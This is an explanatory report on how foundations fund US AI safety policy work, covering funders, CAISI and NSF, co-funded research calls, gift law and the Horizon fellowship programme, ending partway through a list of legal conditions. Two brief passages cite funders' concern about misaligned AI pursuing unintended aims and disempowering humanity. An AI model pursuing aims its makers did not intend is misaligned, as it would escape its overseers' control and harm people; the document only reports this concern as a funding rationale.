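# Philanthropic funding of US AI safety policy and the dispute over its political leanings

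## The funders, the federal bodies and the terms of the dispute

Foundations and wealthy individuals in the US spend money to help the federal government decide what to do about the dangers of artificial intelligence. They announce programmes that match a White House priority, fund research schemes jointly with federal agencies, pay the salaries of specialists on fixed terms in government offices, and support the research organisations that advise officials.

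Critics object to this money on different grounds. Some on the right call the donors left-wing. Others complain that the money steers officials towards speculative risks, or towards rules that suit the AI companies. The word "ideological" can refer to any of these complaints, so two people who use it may mean different things.

### Four legal forms

US tax law sorts the organisations involved into a few types, which determine how much each may lobby and how much it must disclose to the public.

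A private foundation is a tax-exempt charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family and mainly makes grants to others. It must publish those grants every year, and the tax code effectively bars it from lobbying. The Ford and MacArthur foundations are examples.

A public charity also falls under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but it normally has several sources of support. It may do a limited amount of lobbying, and its donors' names are generally not public.

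A 501(c)(4) group is a tax-exempt advocacy organisation. It may lobby without limit, do some election work and keep its donors' names private, but its donors get no charitable tax deduction.

A donor-advised fund is an account that a donor opens at a public charity. Donors take the tax deduction when they pay money in and later recommend grants, which the charity makes in its own name.

The distinction between the first two types is less informative than it sounds. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, is a 501(c)(3) organisation and not a private foundation, but its *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that a single donor supplied 99 percent of its revenue that year. That donor, Lightcone Foundation, gave $45.2 million of the $45.4 million total, and the institute's executive director sits on the foundation's board. The statements do not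 identify the original source of the money.

### Public-interest funders

The donors fall into two groups, which mean different things by "AI safety". Public-interest funders are foundations that focus their AI grants on rights, democracy, work and accountability. Those named most often are Ford, MacArthur, the Omidyar Network (set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar) and the Open Society Foundations (set up by financier George Soros).

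These foundations came to AI late and brought concerns from their earlier work. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) identifies Ford by its social-justice work, MacArthur by its support for climate and criminal-justice reform, and Omidyar by its grants on technology and democracy. For them, safe AI is roughly AI that does not take away people's rights or livelihoods and over which the public has some say. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) quotes a statement by MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, that the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to a handful of companies and their leaders.

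A yearly total for AI spending is not readily available for any of the four foundations. Ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar but not Open Society, have pledged $500 million over five years under the name Humanity AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year for all ten together, but it is a pledge rather than a record of spending, and its subjects include the arts and education.

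### Catastrophic-risk funders

Catastrophic-risk funders make AI grants mainly to prevent very large harms from advanced systems. The biggest by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It chooses the grants, and most of the money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Other donors have also become significant, and the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that they provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed across all causes in 2025.

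Coefficient Giving's call for proposals on AI governance, in a copy kept by Longterm Wiki, lists extreme risks that include the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in the call that scientists still dispute the nature and extent of such risks, but describes them as plausible.

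Coefficient Giving's commitments have risen steeply. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, with more than $1 billion expected for 2026 and $352 million committed in August 2026 alone. The stated reasons are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that the field should be ready for a wave of new donors who may be coming. As late as March, the chief executive had warned in a letter that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

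Those figures cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (training and recruiting people), so they are a poor guide to how much goes to influencing Washington. Totals also differ between sources. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum that describes many of its numbers as best guesses, adds up Coefficient Giving's published grants for 2025 to about $400 million.

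The Survival and Flourishing Fund is much smaller. It organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. In 2025 twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, Tallinn added his own estimates, and the combined estimates determined the grant amounts. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) puts the total at $34.92 million, and the fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Tallinn also gives outside the fund. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) counts $51 million in grants from his donations in 2024. For him, safety means the survival of sentient life, and his published priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches.

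The third member of the group, the Future of Life Institute, both receives and makes grants. Its total spending rose from about $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025, of which $26.7 million went to other charities as grants. It says its AI grants are meant to keep the technology beneficial to humanity, and it works on catastrophic risk more broadly. On its *Finances* web page, the institute names Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as its largest donor by far and says he has no role in its decisions. Tallinn has a role in those decisions because he sits on the board. The institute refuses money from Big Tech and from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

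Effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most measurable good, is behind much of this giving. It grew up in Silicon Valley and Oxford in the 2010s around global poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare, and many of its followers later turned to humanity's long-term future and to AI in particular. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) found that most of the well-funded AI policy groups that had recently appeared in the capital had links to the movement. By then Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. Some people with EA pasts had started to play them down after the 2022 arrest of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who had been one of the movement's biggest backers. The label is therefore a poor guide to who belongs, since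 some people who share EA's concerns reject it and some who take the grants don't share the philosophy.

The two groups of donors also overlap. The Packard Foundation, one of the Humanity AI ten, has given $450,000 in two grants for a series of meetings where leading scientists discuss how to reduce risks from AI, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* entry. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which belongs to the other group, lists separate tracks for freedom and fairness alongside the main one. At least one large new donor, the OpenAI Foundation, fits neither group. This nonprofit, which owns a large stake in the company OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025, but the *Bulletin* expects about $250 million from it in 2026.

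### The federal bodies

The most important federal office is a small one inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), to assess risks and publish benchmarks. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

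The office changed its name a second time in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, though most writing about it still uses CAISI.

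The second change affected the wording far more than the work. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely follows the one from June 2025. The centre makes voluntary agreements with AI developers, tests their models for capabilities that could threaten national security (cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), assesses foreign systems and helps industry write voluntary standards. The list does not include discrimination, jobs or civil rights. The centre's remit is therefore much closer to the interests of the catastrophic-risk funders than to those of the public-interest funders, even though the administration removed the word "safety" from its name.

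The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, operates on a much larger scale. Congressional negotiators rejected a White House request to cut its budget by 57 percent and settled on $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. Its leadership is less secure. The acting head leaves at the end of 2026, and the vote on the president's nominee will probably fall to the next Senate, which Democrats will lead, according to AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026).

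The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president and coordinates research policy across agencies. The Super Intelligence Force, a group under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, has existed since October 2026 and was given 120 days to recommend a federal response to advanced AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

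In Congress, the House Science Committee writes the laws that define these agencies' purposes. In June 2026 it approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put CAISI into law for the first time, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The appropriations committees decide what the agencies may spend. One annual bill covers the Commerce Department (which includes NIST), NSF and OSTP, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

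### Why the government takes outside help

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the total at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer is a news outlet on AI policy and names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. CAISI's British counterpart has almost six times that $15 million and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) leaves out the loan and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one, so both accounts imply a British budget between $80 million and $90 million.

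The gap between CAISI's budget and private money is wider. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed thirty-five times CAISI's yearly appropriation. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, notes that an AI company reportedly offered one researcher a pay package worth twenty times CAISI's budget.

Salaries are the harder part of the problem. OSTP director Michael Kratsios told the House Science Committee in July 2026 that people able to test advanced models can easily earn more in the private sector, and that CAISI has to be able to bring them in for "tours of duty". Even Coefficient Giving says it cannot match what the companies pay. Obernolte's bill would raise CAISI's budget to $20 million, although he thinks the real need is nearer $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

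Transformer reports a widely held view that the centre has some of the best technical people in Washington. But it has too few of them for its list of tasks, which creates an opening for outsiders who bring research, staff or money. The shortage also leaves the centre little time to check the advice it gets for free.

For NSF, by contrast, a few tens of millions from a foundation would be a very small share of its budget, so need alone does not explain why it would want partners. But *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios told the same hearing that total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, and a partner's contribution would let NSF do more with a programme it already wants to run.

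### Three meanings of "ideological"

When an outsider fills such a gap, people are likely to ask about the outsider's motives. People who call a funder ideological may mean any of three things.

Partisan lean means which party a donor supports. Evidence of it usually has to come from individuals, because the law bars 501(c)(3) organisations from backing candidates.

A funder's policy lean refers to the rules it wants, such as more testing before release or fewer limits on developers. Investing News Network was describing policy lean when it wrote that the renamed CAISI showed a "sharp ideological divergence" from its predecessor, meaning a turn from restraint towards competitiveness.

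A funder's worldview is its view of which risks are important. Matsakis used the word in this sense when she placed several new think tanks in one "broad ideological tradition", whose adherents mainly worry that AI might displace humans as the most powerful beings on the planet. She added that the groups might well disagree on specifics.

A funder's concern about extinction from AI does not determine its policy positions or the politics of the groups it supports. Most grants from Jaan Tallinn's fund go to reducing that risk, yet in July 2023 it gave $189,000 in general support to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the American right. Records collected by Longterm Wiki list the foundation again as the receiving charity for a 2025 grant. Tallinn leans towards restrictive AI policy, but Coefficient Giving, which shares his concern, recently approved $10 million towards an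 institute where mathematicians will work on AI safety, a grant that supports no party or regulation.

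## Public commitments and jointly funded research programmes

Foundations and federal officials announce some of their partnerships, which take two forms. In aligned giving, foundations spend their own money on a government's announced priorities, and none of it passes through the government. In co-funding, a foundation and an agency both pay into one programme under a written agreement. The Biden administration used both forms in 2023 and 2024.

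### The ten-foundation commitment

On 1 November 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris, in Britain for an international summit on AI safety, announced that ten foundations had committed more than $200 million to work on AI. The White House named them as the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Democracy Fund, the Ford Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the MacArthur Foundation, the Kapor Foundation, the Mozilla Foundation, Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. Open Philanthropy, Jaan Tallinn's fund and the Future of Life Institute were not on the list. The same fact sheet announced the creation of AISI, but the foundations' money was for other things. They agreed to coordinate new giving around five pillars:

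1. protecting democracy and rights
2. innovation in the public interest
3. helping workers through the changes AI brings
4. transparency and accountability
5. international rules and norms

The White House described the money as advancing "the priorities laid out by the Vice President", and the foundations' joint statement, which the Ford Foundation published, referred to needs Harris had identified that day. But under the five headings, the statement also describes work that the foundations were already supporting after years of investment, so Harris was endorsing subjects they had largely chosen for themselves. Neither document records who suggested the headings.

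Each foundation kept its own money and picked its own grantees. Beasley (2023) reported in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* that Ford mostly gives its AI grantees several years of general operating support. Grantees can spend this money as they see fit, so a vice president's list of priorities has little influence over it.

The government put in no money but gave the foundations publicity and the standing of official partners, which some of them promoted. The Kapor Foundation wrote that it was partnering with Harris and that the effort should work "in tandem" with President Biden's executive order on AI, so that government and philanthropy would both advance equity. A senior executive called Harris's leadership "deeply needed and appreciated" in Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023). The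 administration could point to $200 million of activity that required nothing from Congress.

Funders can tie a joint pledge to any government executive's priorities. In May 2024, Kapor, Omidyar and the San Francisco Foundation pledged money in response to an executive order on AI from California Governor Gavin Newsom, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *National Funders Commit $25 Million to Center Equity in AI* (2024).

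### How much of the money was new

Probably not much of the $200 million was new, although the announcements could easily be read as promising new money. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) wrote that it was joining a coalition "to invest $200 million". But the MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* (2023) described the members as "already investing" more than that, with plans for further coordinated action. Beasley's article first says that the coalition "will invest" at least $200 million, then reports that the members had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more they would spend.

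One member's contribution supports MacArthur's version. Cino and Perkins (2023) report in *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* that the Heising-Simons Foundation took part through an existing fund, which had awarded over $3 million in 2023 by the day of the announcement. The grantees included the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two groups that study the harm AI does to people now.

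Omidyar's contribution looks more like new money. On 5 December 2023 Omidyar Network (2023) announced an "initial" $30 million for work on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) and described it as part of the White House initiative. Among the recipients were:

- the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, part of the country's main union federation, to help workers tell their stories to Congress and state legislatures
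- AI Now, a research institute, for policy work on oversight and the concentration of power in the tech industry
- Economic Security Project Action, an advocacy group, to develop proposals for AI governance, including publicly available alternatives to commercial AI
- Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, to expand its auditing and evaluation of AI systems
- private venture capital funds, to back companies using generative AI in medical diagnosis, chip design and car batteries, among other fields

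The venture funds are an odd fit with a programme about protecting the public, though "innovation in the public interest" is broad enough to cover them. Omidyar gave no amount for any recipient. According to InfluenceWatch, the conservative Capital Research Center's database of advocacy groups, the $30 million instead launched a single organisation called the AI Collaborative. Omidyar's announcement is the better guide to what the money was for, because it describes a range of grants and investments and does not mention that organisation.

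Omidyar's $30 million and the Heising-Simons grants together make up only about a sixth of the $200 million, even if all of Omidyar's money counts towards it. A breakdown of the rest by foundation is not readily available, nor is a public account of the meeting that the foundations promised to hold in 2024 to review progress.

### The reaction in the conservative press

Within days the Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative news service that calls itself nonpartisan, described the ten as "largely liberal" and reported that the administration was enlisting them to advance its AI agenda. Most of the article is about their other grantees. Omidyar Network had given more than $400,000 to Accountable Tech, which campaigned for advertisers to leave Twitter after Elon Musk bought it. Democracy Fund, which Pierre Omidyar also founded, had paid $130,000 for a portal for reporting election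 misinformation on social media in 2020. The Open Society Foundations had supported two British groups, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue and the Global Disinformation Index, which the news service accused of working to suppress conservative speech and news outlets. The news service also reported that Omidyar gave $250,000 to NeverTrump PAC in 2016.

A second article from the Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), on Omidyar's $30 million, repeated much of this and now called the funders "left-wing".

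The donation to NeverTrump PAC shows one donor's opinion of one candidate. The other grants concern social media much more than AI, although Accountable Tech had also published a report recommending the Food and Drug Administration as a model for regulating AI. All of the examples involve Omidyar's organisations or the Open Society Foundations, and the articles contain no comparable examples for Ford, MacArthur, Packard or the other four members.

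The foundations' own statement gives critics better material. Under democracy, it lists defending free and fair elections and "combating disinformation", the activity that the Daily Caller News Foundation regards as censorship. It also promises work to:

- hold AI companies accountable for racial, social and economic bias
- address monopoly in the tech industry
- strengthen workers' power and bring labour's priorities into technology policy
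- guard historically marginalised communities against harm

Most of this is closer to the Democratic platform than the Republican one, so the statement does show a policy lean. But it endorses no party or bill, and some of its aims, such as clean elections and better public services, have support well beyond the left. The broader charge of left-wing bias needs evidence from more than one announcement.

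The Daily Caller News Foundation had good grounds for reporting that Harris had set the aims, because the foundations had said so. It was less careful in listing those aims. It gave the second as helping lawmakers establish "equitable policy", a phrase from one of several examples under the pillar on innovation.

The foundations tied the pledge to Harris personally, which made it hard to continue under a Republican president, especially after she ran against Trump in 2024.

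### Humanity AI

The network's fate after Trump took office in January 2025 is unclear. The fact sheet announcing its launch remains in an archive of the Biden White House website, but no notice that the network closed or changed its name is readily available.

On 14 October 2025 ten foundations launched Humanity AI, a $500 million coalition co-chaired by Omidyar and MacArthur. Six of the ten had been in the 2023 group: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar and Packard. The other four, the Doris Duke Foundation, the Lumina Foundation, the Mellon Foundation and Siegel Family Endowment, were new. Democracy Fund, Heising-Simons, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund had been in the 2023 group but were not founding members of Humanity AI. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) does not mention the earlier initiative.

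The subjects overlap about as much as the members do. Humanity AI kept democracy and work, added education and the humanities, and replaced the pillar on international rules with one on security, which covers AI risks in sectors such as energy. Some of the grantees are also the same. AI Now, an Omidyar grantee in 2023, is among the early Humanity AI grantees that The Marietta Times (2025) listed, along with the National Black Tech Ecosystem Association and a civil-rights project at Howard University's law school.

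Humanity AI continues much of the membership and agenda of the 2023 group, which had a link to the White House. The biggest difference is that the government has no part in Humanity AI. No official announced it, and its founders chose the priorities themselves. They do use the phrase "aligned grantmaking", as in MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People*, but here it means that the members' grants line up with one another.

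Humanity AI also has a more formal structure. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, a nonprofit that manages money for other donors, runs its pooled fund, and the plan included a small staff under an executive director. Members make grants jointly and also on their own with input from the group, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*. The pooled fund made its first awards in May 2026. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports $8 million in grants and another $10 million for a future open call. The Ford Foundation counted twelve recipients. The $18 million is under 4 percent of the $500 million pledge, but it is a poor measure of progress because members also make grants separately. MacArthur describes the $500 million as new investment, which is a clearer promise than the foundations made in 2023.

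### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

In co-funding, by contrast, public money goes into the same programme as the donor's. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) invited proposals from university researchers and nonprofit laboratories, and offered $20 million over two years for work on making machine-learning systems safe "with high levels of confidence". NSF's partners were Open Philanthropy and its main backer, Good Ventures.

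Open Philanthropy lists a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme, under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. The call does not give the partners' share, but if this grant was their whole contribution, the donors supplied a quarter of the planned $20 million and NSF supplied the rest.

NSF issued the call and named four of its own programme directors as the contacts. The call describes the programme as building on the "joint goals" of NSF and the two funders, but does not record who drafted what. Some of the wording is close to the concerns of catastrophic-risk funders. One failure that researchers are meant to prevent is a system "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is nearly a definition of misaligned AI. The call also invites research on ways to reverse-engineer the internal logic of trained models. It excludes research on defending systems against attackers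 and projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better performance.

However, NSF justified the programme by pointing to healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous machines, and did not mention human extinction in the call for proposals. A researcher with no interest in effective altruism could have applied without changing research topic.

The choice of winners followed NSF's normal procedure:

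1. An NSF programme officer sends each proposal to outside experts, usually between three and ten of them.
2. The experts judge it on intellectual merit and broader benefit to society, and on requirements specific to the call, such as a plan for validating the safety claims.
3. The programme officer recommends an award or a rejection to a division director.
4. If the director approves, a grants officer checks the finances and makes the award.

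Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the proposals, the experts' anonymized comments and the panel summaries. The call gave them no vote or veto and left award decisions to NSF. It also barred their employees from taking part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. Winners had to acknowledge the funders in their publications, and NSF agreed to give the funders the projects' annual and final reports.

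NSF announced $10.9 million for eleven projects in the first round of awards. These do not look like the choices of a donor preoccupied with human extinction. Many of the projects concern robots, self-driving cars and other autonomous systems, and one is about power systems. Two deal directly with systems that generate content: a Harvard project on mathematical guarantees for generative AI, and work at UCLA and the University of Illinois on checking the safety of AI-generated sequences. The summary of the UCLA and Illinois project includes preventing bias and discrimination among its benefits, the kind of aim that Ford or MacArthur might have funded.

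A list of winners cannot show how much the donors mattered. Even if they had no effect on which proposals won, they may have been the reason NSF put $15 million into this subject rather than another.

### Responsible Design, Development and Deployment of Technologies

In January 2024 NSF opened a programme with public-interest donors. NSF's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* (2024) offered $16 million to teams working out how to build ethical, legal and community concerns into new technology from the start. Its three priority areas were AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention. The partners were the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, Siegel Family Endowment, Pivotal Ventures (Melinda French Gates's organisation) and a fund belonging to former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy.

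This call also does not break down the contributions. Inside Philanthropy's *Can Philanthropy and Government Work Together to Drive Socially Responsible Tech?* describes the programme as "mostly public money", which would put the five partners' combined share below $8 million. Their individual shares are hard to separate because the philanthropic money came through a collaborative fund that Ford and other donors already used for what they call public interest technology.

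The ReDDDoT partners had slightly less access to the selection process than Open Philanthropy did. They took no part in the review and did not intend to observe the panels, although NSF could show them proposals and unattributed reviews "as appropriate". The rules were looser in another respect, because the ReDDDoT call does not ban partners' employees from joining a proposal. The call also commits the partners to annual contributions. This could give them some influence over later rounds, since NSF would have a reason to keep them content if it wanted the next year's money, but there is no evidence that any of them used it.

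The programme's language is close to Ford's. One of its goals is to empower "economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations" to take part in developing technology. When NSF announced it, Ford's president, Darren Walker, called it "a collaboration and a covenant between philanthropy and government" and warned that unaccountable technology endangers social justice.

Not all of that can be attributed to the donors. In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which the ReDDDoT call cites as its basis, Congress told NSF to build research partnerships with nonprofits and other groups and to work on reducing technology's risks to society. NSF also had its own commitment to diversity, which appears in the standard text of both calls. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call cites no comparable instruction from Congress on its subject, so the case that donors affected NSF's agenda is somewhat stronger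 there, even though the programme sounds less political.

The ReDDDoT partners were open about wanting more government funding for public interest technology, which Inside Philanthropy reports was one of their main goals. Michelle Shevin, a senior programme manager at Ford, conceded that $16 million was "not a huge amount of money" but called it a signal to companies and researchers that the field was growing in importance. In the first round, NSF awarded more than $18 million to 44 teams, although the call had expected at most 36.

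### The power to accept gifts

Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, federal officials who receive money for the government, including donations, must pay it into the Treasury unless another law allows otherwise. The rule protects Congress's control over spending, because an agency with its own outside income could do things that Congress had declined to fund.

The National Science Foundation Act makes an exception for NSF, allowing it to receive and use donated funds as long as the donor attaches no restriction other than that they be used for NSF's general purposes. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has a separate power to accept gifts that help with the department's work.

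The condition in NSF's law limits what donors can ask for. It appears to forbid, for example, a gift that requires NSF to give the donor a veto over awards. Open Philanthropy gave its $5 million specifically for one programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, and it is less obvious how that gift meets the condition. NSF could reply that any programme it has decided to run serves its general purposes, but it does not explain its legal reasoning in either call.

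Aligned giving does not require a statute that lets the government accept gifts. Harris could announce the foundations' $200 million without one because none of the money went to the government.

### Where preferences enter and what the public can check

In aligned giving, the funder decides nearly everything. Harris could name five subjects, but Omidyar alone decided that one of them called for a grant to a union federation's technology institute and another for investment in battery companies. The government risks little, because it spends nothing and has no duty to follow the grantees' advice. The main risk is that the White House appears to endorse grants it has not vetted.

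A donor that co-funds a research programme has the most room for influence before any researcher applies. Its offer of money can help decide whether the programme exists, and its discussions with the agency can affect the programme's subject, exclusions and review criteria. Once proposals arrive, NSF's rules leave the donor little formal say. The ban on vetoes is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a donor that has helped define the programme can influence the research without choosing among proposals. Its contribution may also bring in several times as much public money.

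The public can check far more about the NSF programmes than about the ten-foundation pledge. NSF published the rules, names the winners and posts a plain summary of each project's results when the project ends. The pledge is almost impossible to audit because the foundations' published grant lists don't show which grants counted towards the $200 million, and money that goes into venture capital funds is not a grant.

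Donors have the most room for influence in the early stage of co-funding, which is also the stage outsiders can see least. The published calls for proposals do not include the written agreements between NSF and its partners, or any record of what the partners asked for. NSF also keeps reviews confidential, so the public could not read the experts' comments on rejected proposals, although Open Philanthropy could.

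## Fellows in government whose salaries are paid from outside

Donors can also fund fellowships, in which a specialist works in a government office for a fixed term while an outside organisation pays the salary. The office gets a full-time expert at little or no cost, and the expert gets a way into a policy career. The donor has no formal say over the work, but a fellow is much closer to government decisions than a university researcher on a co-funded grant. Congressional fellows prepare hearings, brief legislators and help draft bills.

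The most prominent example in AI is the Horizon Institute for Public Service. This Washington nonprofit recruits specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies, and places them in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

### Where Horizon's money comes from

Horizon began as a project of Open Philanthropy. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications for a fellowship on AI and biotechnology, and said that managing the long-term effects of such technologies was one of its top priorities. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist who had helped start a technology think tank at Georgetown University, ran the project. He had no nonprofit of his own at the time, so Open Philanthropy hosted the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

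Launch grants from Open Philanthropy then helped Horizon become a separate nonprofit, which spent $2.66 million in its first independent year. Zwetsloot said in November 2023 that Horizon now had to raise money from many sources. The Chronicle named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

The original backers were still very important. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. That is more than four times what Horizon spent in its first independent year. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation has given millions more, but it makes grants on behalf of wealthy people with donor-advised funds, so its grants do not show who provided the money. A full breakdown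 of Horizon's income by donor is not readily available.

### How a fellow gets a post

The process takes most of a year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives a deadline of 30 August 2026 for the 2027 class, and Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, provide references and complete a short paid work test. They do not need policy experience, but competitive candidates have usually shown some expertise in their technology.

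From January to March the new fellows train remotely and part-time, so they can keep their jobs. They learn how the federal government works and practise skills such as memo writing, then meet policy specialists over a weekend in Washington. In April and May they choose which offices to approach for a placement, and Horizon helps with introductions, feedback on applications and interview practice. Horizon starts paying them a full-time salary when the placement begins, usually in the summer.

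| Level | Typical experience | First term | Base salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow (think tanks only) | Under 3 years, no PhD | 6 months | $78,000 |
| Fellow | 3 years or more, or a PhD | 12 months | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow | 12 years or more, including leadership | 12 months | $190,000 or more |

Fellows at every level also get $17,000 towards benefits, $3,000 for professional development and up to $3,000 for moving to Washington. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000, and Zwetsloot said he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. Pay at that level has since risen by almost a quarter. The senior level is new this year.

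Nearly all fellows find a post, and most receive more than one offer, because offices want expert staff they don't have to pay. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2021 call that TechCongress, an older fellowship, had received seven offers for each of its fellows the year before. Because fellows and offices choose each other, Horizon's main influence is over whom it admits and what it teaches them, and it has much less control over where they go.

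In an early 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service said it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022. By July, it described a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni.

### The work and the job afterwards

Most of the public argument about Horizon goes back to Politico's 2023 investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators who were leading work on AI legislation with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers. Horizon had also placed fellows with the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the departments of Defense, Homeland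 Security and State.

The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows placed in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones by 2025. Horizon had also placed fellows in the Commerce Department, the White House and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

Under Horizon's terms, the host directs and supervises everything a fellow does. The subjects vary widely. One fellow helped run the health department's programme of free home COVID tests and masks, and others have worked on auditing AI tools for equity. A fellow at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, worked on a subject much closer to Open Philanthropy's own priorities, studying whether those controls could reduce the combined risks of AI and biology.

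Horizon reports that over 90 percent of its alumni have moved into full-time roles in policy and government. That category appears broad enough to include think tanks, so the figure does not show how many became public employees. Some did, including the fellow at the Senate Commerce Committee, whom the committee later hired full-time. When an office hires its fellow, taxpayers take over the salary, and the grant continues to have an effect after the donor stops paying. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable review by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, concluded that it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. Horizon had made just over 50 placements at the time.

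### The law for executive agencies

Section 209 of Title 18 of the US Code generally makes it a crime for executive branch employees to accept a salary, or a supplement to one, for their government work from any source except the US government. It is also a crime to pay them. The section exempts people who serve the government without compensation, so a fellow who draws no federal pay may fall outside the ban.

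For nonprofits, the main legal route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. It allows temporary assignments between federal agencies and outside bodies, on these conditions:

- **Who may go.** The person must work for a state, local or tribal government, a university or another eligible organisation. Under U.S. Code's *Title 5*, a nonprofit is eligible if one of its principal functions is offering services such as advice, research or education to governments or to universities concerned with public management. The person must have held a career position with that employer for at least 90 days.
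- **Who approves it.** The host agency certifies that the nonprofit is eligible, and other agencies can rely on that certificate.
- **How long it lasts.** An assignment can run for two years, and the agency can extend it for up to two more. Either the agency or the outside employer can end it at any time.
- **Who pays.** The two sides negotiate. The agency may pay all, some or none of the cost.

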